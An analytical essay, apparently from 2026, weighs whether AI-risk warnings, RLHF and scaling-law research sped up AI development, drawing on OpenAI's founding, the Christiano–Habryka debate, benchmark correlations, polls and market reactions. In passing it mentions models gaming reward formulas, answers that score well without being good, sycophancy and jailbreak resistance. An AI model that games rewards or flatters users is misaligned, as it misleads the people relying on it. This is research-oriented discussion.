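This story is not evidence, but it corrects the one that critics of those who warned about AI tend to assume, in which AI comes later and people use the extra years well. It also has weaknesses. Companies might have noticed the value of larger models long before 2027, since Google and Facebook were already running bigger experiments in 2017. Researchers might also have taken up safety without prompting once they saw models misbehave. And because the story removes DeepMind and Anthropic along with OpenAI, it doesn't show what OpenAI alone added.

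Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher, also made this comparison. A week after the board dismissed Altman, he wrote that Altman's record on safety was "far from perfect" but better by a huge margin than the next most likely outcomes. Achiam disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company. He had opposed its commercial plans in 2019, and Musk had once called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for challenging him over AI safety, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. He was therefore willing to disagree with the people in charge, but his judgement is still an insider's opinion about outcomes that did not happen.

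Other people who worried about AI thought from the start that OpenAI would make things worse. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within days of the launch, compared OpenAI's plan to sending every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb. The founders had argued that many AIs would be safer than one, because a single AI might go wrong or fall into the hands of a "Dr. Evil". The essay replied that we have no right to expect anyone at all to have control of the first superintelligence. The same reply appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*.

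A correspondent emailed Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. So they knew of the objection within weeks of starting. But the objection was mainly to giving the technology away, and they could address it by keeping their work secret, without slowing down.

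Landau-Taylor says he raised the broader objection in 2013, when he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might inspire people to build AGI. He recalls that both agreed it was entirely plausible. The conversations were private, and he was recounting them twelve years later.

Whether OpenAI's founding did net harm depends on how much sooner it made AI arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that each month earlier that AI arrives raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because researchers have less time to prepare. A speed-up of 36 months would then add 3.6 points. Suppose also that having founders who worried about safety lowers the risk by 2 points. The founding would then have done net harm only if it sped up AI by more than 20 months.

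Speeding up AI may not have been harmful. Landau-Taylor himself thinks that American institutions are getting worse, and that if AGI were coming soon, he would want it sooner, before they decay further. On his own view, then, speeding up AI did no harm, and his charge that the warnings about AI backfired depends on the belief of the people who gave them that a delay would be useful.

### Four probabilities multiplied

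The whole chain can be much less likely than any of its four links, because their probabilities multiply. Someone who finds each link believable may therefore be too confident in the chain. The percentages below are illustrative, and each one assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | Probability of this link | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings reached the founders | 98% | 98% |
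| Without them, the founders would not have started OpenAI when they did | 65% | 64% |
| OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by at least six months | 50% | 32% |
| The speed-up did more harm than the founders' concern for safety did good | 40% | 13% |

Someone more sympathetic to Landau-Taylor might put the links at 99%, 85%, 70% and 60%, which makes the whole chain 35% likely. If all four links were equally likely, each would have to be at least 84% likely for the chain to exceed 50%.

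The second and last links are also in tension. If fear of AI did move the founders, they probably cared about safety, which makes the last link less likely. If they were ambitious men using the language of safety to raise money and hire people, the last link becomes more likely but the second fails. An accuser who argues both that the warnings caused OpenAI and that its founders never meant what they said about safety weakens the charge, because each claim undermines a link the charge needs.

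The remaining 87% includes the possibilities that the warnings made no difference and that they did harm through DeepMind instead. The claim that OpenAI's founding did net harm therefore remains "plausible but untested", although the first link, from fear of AI to the founding, is about as well documented as anything in the company's history.

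## Whether research on human feedback sped up AI products

Critics blame safety researchers' inventions, as well as their warnings, for the race to build AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj wrote in 2026 that RLHF "turned out to be essential for building the dangerous thing". On this account, RLHF made a chatbot good enough for millions of people to use, and the chatbot's success drew Google, Microsoft and others into a race that leaves less time to make AI safe.

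### From comparing answers to training a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, so someone has to specify the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that this is hard for a goal such as cleaning a table, because a robot may satisfy a crude formula without doing what anybody wanted. They connected this problem to worries about misaligned AI. They instead showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. After about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

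OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
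3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. A penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step discouraged answers that scored well without being good.

If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the reward model's prediction is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

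If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The scores therefore measure what a few dozen people liked, and those people agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

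### What the preferences added

Critics most often cite the finding that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness on their customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. The claim that RLHF made language models more useful to OpenAI's customers counts as "shown" because the study compared models with the same architecture but different training.

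But a company without RLHF could have adapted GPT-3 in other ways before selling it. Ouyang and colleagues also tested several substitutes, all with 175 billion parameters. Two of them were versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, which are collections of public language tasks with written instructions. This training doesn't require anyone to rank the model's answers.

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
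|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% |

The figure would have been 50% for a substitute as good as InstructGPT. None came close, but imitation and better prompts each closed at least a third of the gap. So "essential" is too strong a word for RLHF, though it was clearly better than the alternatives in this test.

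The test may also understate what a company could have done without RLHF. The public datasets contain mostly tasks with checkable answers, such as classification, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write text and suggest ideas. A company that relied on imitation would probably have paid for examples covering far more than 13,000 prompts. The experiment did not test what the whole budget could have achieved if spent on the best substitute for RLHF.

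### Christiano's estimate and Habryka's

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

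He weighed several benefits against that drawback. Researchers can't easily study how RLHF fails until somebody has made it work. RLHF also shares parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also thought that holding back useful products would make people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He raised his estimate of that impact by half after seeing the bank UBS's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

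Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and that anyone could easily try it. He preferred to compare two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the later one used a reward model and reinforcement learning, and he thought it was just modestly better. This comparison also has problems, because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, and the earlier model had already used human feedback by learning to imitate the answers that people rated highest.

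Habryka's best example was Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in February that he thought it wasn't commercially viable. He took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and a third participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

The two men disagreed less by the end. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share is smaller. Neither man had measured the effect, and Christiano was judging his own work.

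Habryka also said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled Christiano replying that if this were true, more commercially minded people would already be working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. If old comments confirm his account, they would show that somebody foresaw the effect, though not how large it was.

### If alignment researchers had left it alone

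People in this argument often switch between three meanings of "without RLHF": alignment researchers work on something else, nobody ever develops RLHF, or product teams develop it later. The first would lead to either the second or the third.

The InstructGPT experiment suggests that without any RLHF, chatbots would have been noticeably worse but still usable. A world without RLHF is unlikely, however, because the idea is older than alignment researchers' work on it. Christiano and colleagues listed more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two of them, from 2012 and 2014. They added a way to make that approach work with large neural networks.

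It is harder to say when product teams would have developed RLHF themselves. By July 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). That shows how valuable companies found it, but not that they would have invented it, since former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic and Google had seen ChatGPT succeed. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was a poor example of what people without that motive would do.

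The head start matters only from the moment when the method became useful for products. Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, but the language models of that year were too weak to sell as assistants, with or without RLHF. If product teams would have had the method by the time it was worth money, five years of earlier research sped up nothing. Otherwise, a rough estimate is

acceleration = head start in products × extra pace that RLHF gave to AI progress

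| | RLHF raised the pace by 2% | RLHF raised the pace by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams 6 months late | 4 days | 18 days |
| Product teams 24 months late | 15 days | 73 days |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show how two informed people can estimate speedups as different as days and months. Narrowing the range would require finding out what Google's product teams were trying in 2021 and 2022, before they could copy ChatGPT.

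A short head start also reduces the benefit. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work must have been neutral. He replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well, so his defence works only if the early start was worth more to safety researchers than to companies. He conceded that he had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers would therefore have lost less by waiting for larger models than he had assumed.

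The claim that alignment researchers' work on RLHF sped up AI products by some amount is "supported". The experiment could have found that training on human preferences added nothing, and even Christiano accepts that there was a small acceleration. However, product teams might have developed the method just as soon without that work. The claim of net harm is "plausible but untested", because nobody has measured how much sooner the products arrived or what safety researchers did with the head start.

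### Did scaling laws make huge models look worth the money?

Christiano thought there was a better argument for harm than RLHF, which was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place. The blogger henryaj makes a version of this charge about scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources used in training. In their simplest form,

error in predicting text = a × C^(−b)

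where C is the amount of computing and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the error by 11%, and another tenfold increase reduces it by 11% again. A company that trusts the formula can predict how well an enormous model will do before paying for it. According to henryaj, a small group of people from the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, worked this out early, and nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training without it.

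The main evidence is a passage that henryaj quotes from the journalist Karen Hao. Hao writes that Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and that Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences and later co-founded Anthropic. Many of his colleagues doubted that his plan would work, and some wanted to increase the size more gradually.

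This supports the charge, because it suggests that the decision was not inevitable. But Amodei also had the support of other leaders at OpenAI, who might have chosen a very large model without him. The sceptics' proposal was also a substitute for a scaling law, since a company can train a somewhat larger model, see whether it is better and then decide whether to pay for the next. If that route had required one extra model and nine extra months, OpenAI would still have built large models without Amodei's confidence, but nine months later.

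A scaling law also predicts only how well a model will predict text, while investors want to know how useful customers will find it. Skill at predicting text is a poor guide to usefulness, since raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. An investor in 2020 could not have predicted ChatGPT's success from a scaling law.

Somebody else might have found the same regularity, since fitting a curve to the results of several models is not difficult for a laboratory that already trains them. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that researchers with no connection to alignment had developed both the transformer and the practice of pretraining it on large amounts of text. The claim that safety-minded researchers caused the spending on huge models to happen earlier is "plausible but untested", and henryaj concedes that "perhaps all this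 would have happened anyway". Budget documents from OpenAI and Google could test the claim if they show whether managers approved large training runs because of a predicted curve or because the previous model had impressed them.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A broader suspicion is that much of what researchers call safety work is ordinary capability work under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark correlated with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models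 tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of a kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Does not discriminate in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31% |
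| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company can therefore raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommend reporting how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with general capability.

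These figures don't show that safety research makes AI more capable. More computing power improves a model's results on both kinds of test, so it is a confounder, and the correlation would exist even without any safety research. Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on capability and 35, 55 and 75 on safety. The correlation is 100%. Now suppose a safety technique adds 10 points to each model's safety score and takes one point off its capability score. The order stays the same and the correlation is still 100%, although the technique made every model slightly less capable.

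Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with and without RLHF is better evidence of how a safety technique affects capability. Raters much preferred the model trained with RLHF, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding ordinary text to the training recovered much of the loss. The models people prefer are usually more capable, but RLHF made this one more popular without making it better at everything. If RLHF did speed up the race, it probably did so mainly by making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use and sell.

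## Whether public warnings raise investment and interest in AGI

Public warnings might help to sell AI by making it sound powerful, whereas RLHF helped to sell it by improving the product. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), writes that people who said AGI was near wanted to slow AI down and "instead have only accelerated it". In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

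Others think the danger itself is the selling point. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash, calls the AI companies' own warnings "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want to look extraordinarily powerful and to stop rivals from catching up.

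### Sincere warnings can still sell

Burry's charge is mainly about companies' motives for warning, whereas a claim of backfire is about the warnings' effects. A warning may attract investors or frighten them away, whether it is sincere or cynical. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that such warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If a company warns people in order to sell to them, higher sales mean the warning worked. A claim of backfire applies only to people who warn because they want AI to slow down.

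The timing of a company's warnings is poor evidence of its motive. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings and announced preliminary filings for stock market listings, and Marcus said their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", as The Star reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety, and Burry treated the delay as part of the marketing too. If filing to list and delaying the listing both count as signs of marketing, neither helps to show that the warnings were marketing.

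The companies' advertisements are a slightly better test. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. A company that thought warnings of doom helped sell subscriptions would presumably have tried them in an advertisement. But television commercials are aimed at customers, and investors might respond differently.

### A boom that began before the pause letter

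In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk and others, that called for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was among more than 300 signatories. A second Fortune (2023) article suggested that the statement suited Altman and Amodei because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without committing them to any action.

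A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the pause letter raised investment. The moratorium it called for never happened, and funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. But ChatGPT had started the boom in November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the letter's date. The annual total also includes eleven weeks of funding from before the letter.

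The boom partly caused the letter, since the signatories were reacting to GPT-4. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues make this point in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They write that there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk increased investment, and that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Their explanation is still the better one for most of the rise, but talk of existential risk may have had a smaller effect that nobody has tested for.

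### The same warning, heard by four audiences

A warning may push different people in opposite directions, so a single measure of "interest in AI" could hide the effect.

| Audience | How a warning could speed AI up | How it could slow AI down | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | The product sounds valuable | They expect new laws or lower spending | Money raised, share prices |
| Researchers | AGI sounds achievable and important | They resign or never apply | Applications, resignations |
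| Governments | They fear that a rival will get it first | They regulate it | Military contracts, laws |
| The public | They try the product | They support limits | Use, opinion polls |

For investors, the usual method is an event study, which compares a share's movement around some news with its normal behaviour. The abnormal return of share i on day t is

AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i × R_mt)

R_it is the share's return that day and R_mt is the market's. The investigator estimates α_i and β_i from an earlier period. If β_i is 2, the share usually moves twice as far as the market. The part in brackets is the counterfactual, an estimate of the share's return that day without the news. Adding the abnormal returns over a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which allows for slow reactions.

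Researchers have applied this method to other AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines announcements made early that year. It finds that, around one of them, shares fell most at the firms whose revenue AI agents most directly threatened, but it calls this result exploratory.

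Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, worked back from share prices to events. She identified days when AI shares moved together for reasons that did not affect the rest of the market, then looked at what had happened. The events she lists are acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. The absence of warnings from this list is weak evidence that they seldom moved prices before 2024.

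### Seventy-one weeks to see a rise of 10%

An interrupted time series extends the comparison to anything that somebody counts regularly, such as web searches for "AGI", job applications or money raised. The investigator fits a trend to the weeks before the warning and checks whether funding jumps away from it afterwards:

funding in week t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the warning, 1 after it) + chance variation

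Here c is the size of the jump. Suppose that there is no trend, that we already know average weekly funding, that each week's total typically differs from it by 30%, and that the weeks are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10%, the number of weeks needed after the warning is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 30 ÷ 10]² = 8.4² ≈ 71

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of reaching it.

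| True rise in funding | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 50% | 3 |

The 71 weeks after the pause letter end in July 2024, and the estimate would include the effect of everything else that changed funding in those sixteen months. The 71-week figure also rests on generous assumptions. If the investigator has to estimate the average from earlier weeks, she needs about 142 weeks on each side of the letter, and the earlier ones would begin in 2020, long before ChatGPT. Funding also arrives in large, irregular amounts. The Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised $5 billion in one weekend in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). If weekly totals typically varied by 100% instead of 30%, detecting a rise of 10% would take 784 weeks, or fifteen years.

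This design can't test even the boldest claims about the pause letter, because GPT-4 came out eight days before it and a weekly series can't separate their effects. Without that overlap, a rise of 50% should be visible within a month. Later warnings have the same problem. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to The Star, so any warning at that point came within about three weeks of a release.

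The same arithmetic applies to event studies. If an AI stock's daily abnormal return typically varies by 2% and a warning moves it by 0.5%, a study needs 126 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts about five notable resignations or joint statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. With five events, a study could reliably detect only an average effect of 2.5% or more.

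### What the experiments measured

Researchers can randomly assign people to see different headlines, even though they can't randomly assign the years in which warnings are issued. This gives them an unexposed group for comparison, which the evaluators of the American anti-drug campaign lacked.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, the existential threat headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

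Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk from AI distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, with 4,800 people, those who read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The claim that these headlines consistently make readers care less about immediate harms is therefore "contradicted", at least for the minutes after reading.

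Institutions may behave differently from readers. Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar quoted in Prospect, argues that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiments do not settle the effect on funding or on regulators' attention.

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a discussion that included counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely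 unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved more because people chose from seven broad ranges, so it shifted when only a few people switched range. Most respondents (54 of 89) did not change their answer.

The survey had no control group, and its respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The survey shows that some members of a sympathetic audience reported more worry right after the event, which is weak evidence of how a typical investor or engineer would react.

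Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. Each was randomly assigned one of four passages to read, including an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AGI in the near future, and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages significantly changed respondents' beliefs about AI risk. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

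None of these researchers tested whether a warning makes people more willing to invest in AGI or work on it, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes included petitions, support for regulation and the perceived power of AI, but not investment or careers. Field asked when people thought we should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", but reported the answers by profession and belief and did not compare them across the four passages.

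An experiment could fill this gap without much difficulty. Marcus objects to the message that AGI is *near*, while Serazio's argument is about the message that it is *dangerous*, so an experimenter could vary the two separately. Participants would be split equally into four groups that read both messages, only the first, only the second, or neither. The experimenter could then give everyone a small sum to divide between an AI fund and other investments, or offer a link to job openings at AI companies and record who follows it. If 10% follow the link without a given message and 12% with it, a total of about 7,700 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

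An experiment on public warnings would struggle to recruit the right participants. A few large investors can outweigh millions of ordinary savers, so a warning that puts off almost everyone could still speed AI up if it inspires one very rich person to start a laboratory, as Altman's emails suggest may have happened with OpenAI. There are too few people like Musk for a large experiment, so it would measure the average reader's response. Investigators would still need letters, emails and testimony to study the rare founder.

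### What investors did in September 2026

Coxon resigned on 8 September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him.

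When American markets reopened on Monday, shares in Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%. If warnings of doom attracted investors, these shares should have risen.

Several other things could have moved prices that day. Roytburg reports that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and that investors expected interest rates to rise that week. Mint's *US market crash* reports that chip shares had rallied in the previous session, so part of the fall may have reversed those gains.

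The abnormal return depends heavily on how the investigator adjusts for the rest of the market. Nvidia's shares fell 3.15%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, and Mint reports that the S&P 500 was down 0.6%. If Nvidia's β against that index is 2 and its α is zero, its abnormal return was −3.15 − 2 × (−0.6) = −1.95%. Mint also reports that the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell by as much as 1.7%. With a β of 1.5 against that index, the abnormal return was only −0.6%. Neither figure would be unusual for a share whose abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day. The second may also understate the warnings' effect, because they could have pulled down the whole index, and subtracting its fall would remove part of that effect.

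Amodei's essay contained both a warning and a proposal to slow down, and it was probably the proposal that frightened owners of chip shares. Roytburg reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up by between 1.4% and 2% on Monday morning, although The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that Meta fell in early trading. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. A rising share price may therefore mean that investors expect *less* spending on AI, which makes it an unreliable measure of the investment that Marcus and Serazio have in mind.

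OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so their investors' reaction is even harder to see. On the same Monday, International Business Times mentioned reports that Nvidia was in talks to invest as much as $10 billion in Anthropic. Talks of that size usually take longer than a weekend, so Amodei's essay probably didn't start them. The claim that warnings increase investment in AI remains "plausible but untested", and the little evidence from September is, on balance, against it.

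### Researchers and the public

The evidence about researchers' interest consists of resignations and signatures, with no counts of applicants. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Evidently, many people can believe the warnings and keep building AI. Some may have joined their companies because of the warnings, hoping to make the technology safer.

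Resignations may also make a company much less cautious while slowing it only slightly, if the most worried employees are the ones who leave. Companies could compare how many people applied each week before and after 8 September, but none has published the numbers.

Opinion polls are plentiful, but they are poor evidence of change because pollsters asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% told another firm between 13 and 15 September 2026 that the risk was at least moderate. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate may not think the outcome is likely, so these figures don't show a 10-point rise.

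*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports the results of a question that Reuters and Ipsos repeated. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points.

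Support for restrictions was high before most people could have heard of Coxon. The day after he resigned, a polling firm published a survey in which 68% of likely voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg suggests that the mood also came from opposition to data centres, which had become a majority view in February and March. But after two weeks of warnings, few Americans wanted to speed up AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing it would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

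People can fear AI and still buy it. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. We would need the companies' usage records to tell whether the September warnings led anyone to start or stop using chatbots.

### Do warnings feed a military race?

Marcus's most serious charge concerns governments, which can do more with a dangerous technology than shareholders can. He recounts that Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then made a looser agreement with Altman. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of hype that the people warning about AGI had reinforced. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial argued more broadly that talk of doom fuels a race among nations and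 so increases the risk of conflict involving AI weapons.

Public warnings could plausibly raise investment and interest in AGI, because an official who hears that AI will be immensely powerful and that nobody may be able to control it can accept the first claim and ignore the second. Reactions in September fit this pattern. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump dismissed the risks but said that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and Mint reports that China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering".

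But both governments might have reacted the same way without any warnings about AGI. Companies boast about their models' power, officials can try the models themselves, and each country already had a rival to worry about. A Pentagon memo citing a warning as a reason to acquire the technology would be smoking-gun evidence. Marcus offers no such evidence, and the claim that warnings contribute to a military race is "plausible but untested".

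Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings built support for regulation. There is good evidence that they reached governments. *Big bang, low bar* says that officials discussed existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the claim that the statement influenced what she said is "shown".

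A speech may not lead to a law that makes AI safer. AlgorithmWatch thinks the change of subject suited the industry because it drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so "prevent competition". A new law that results from the warnings could therefore make AI safer, help the largest companies, or both.

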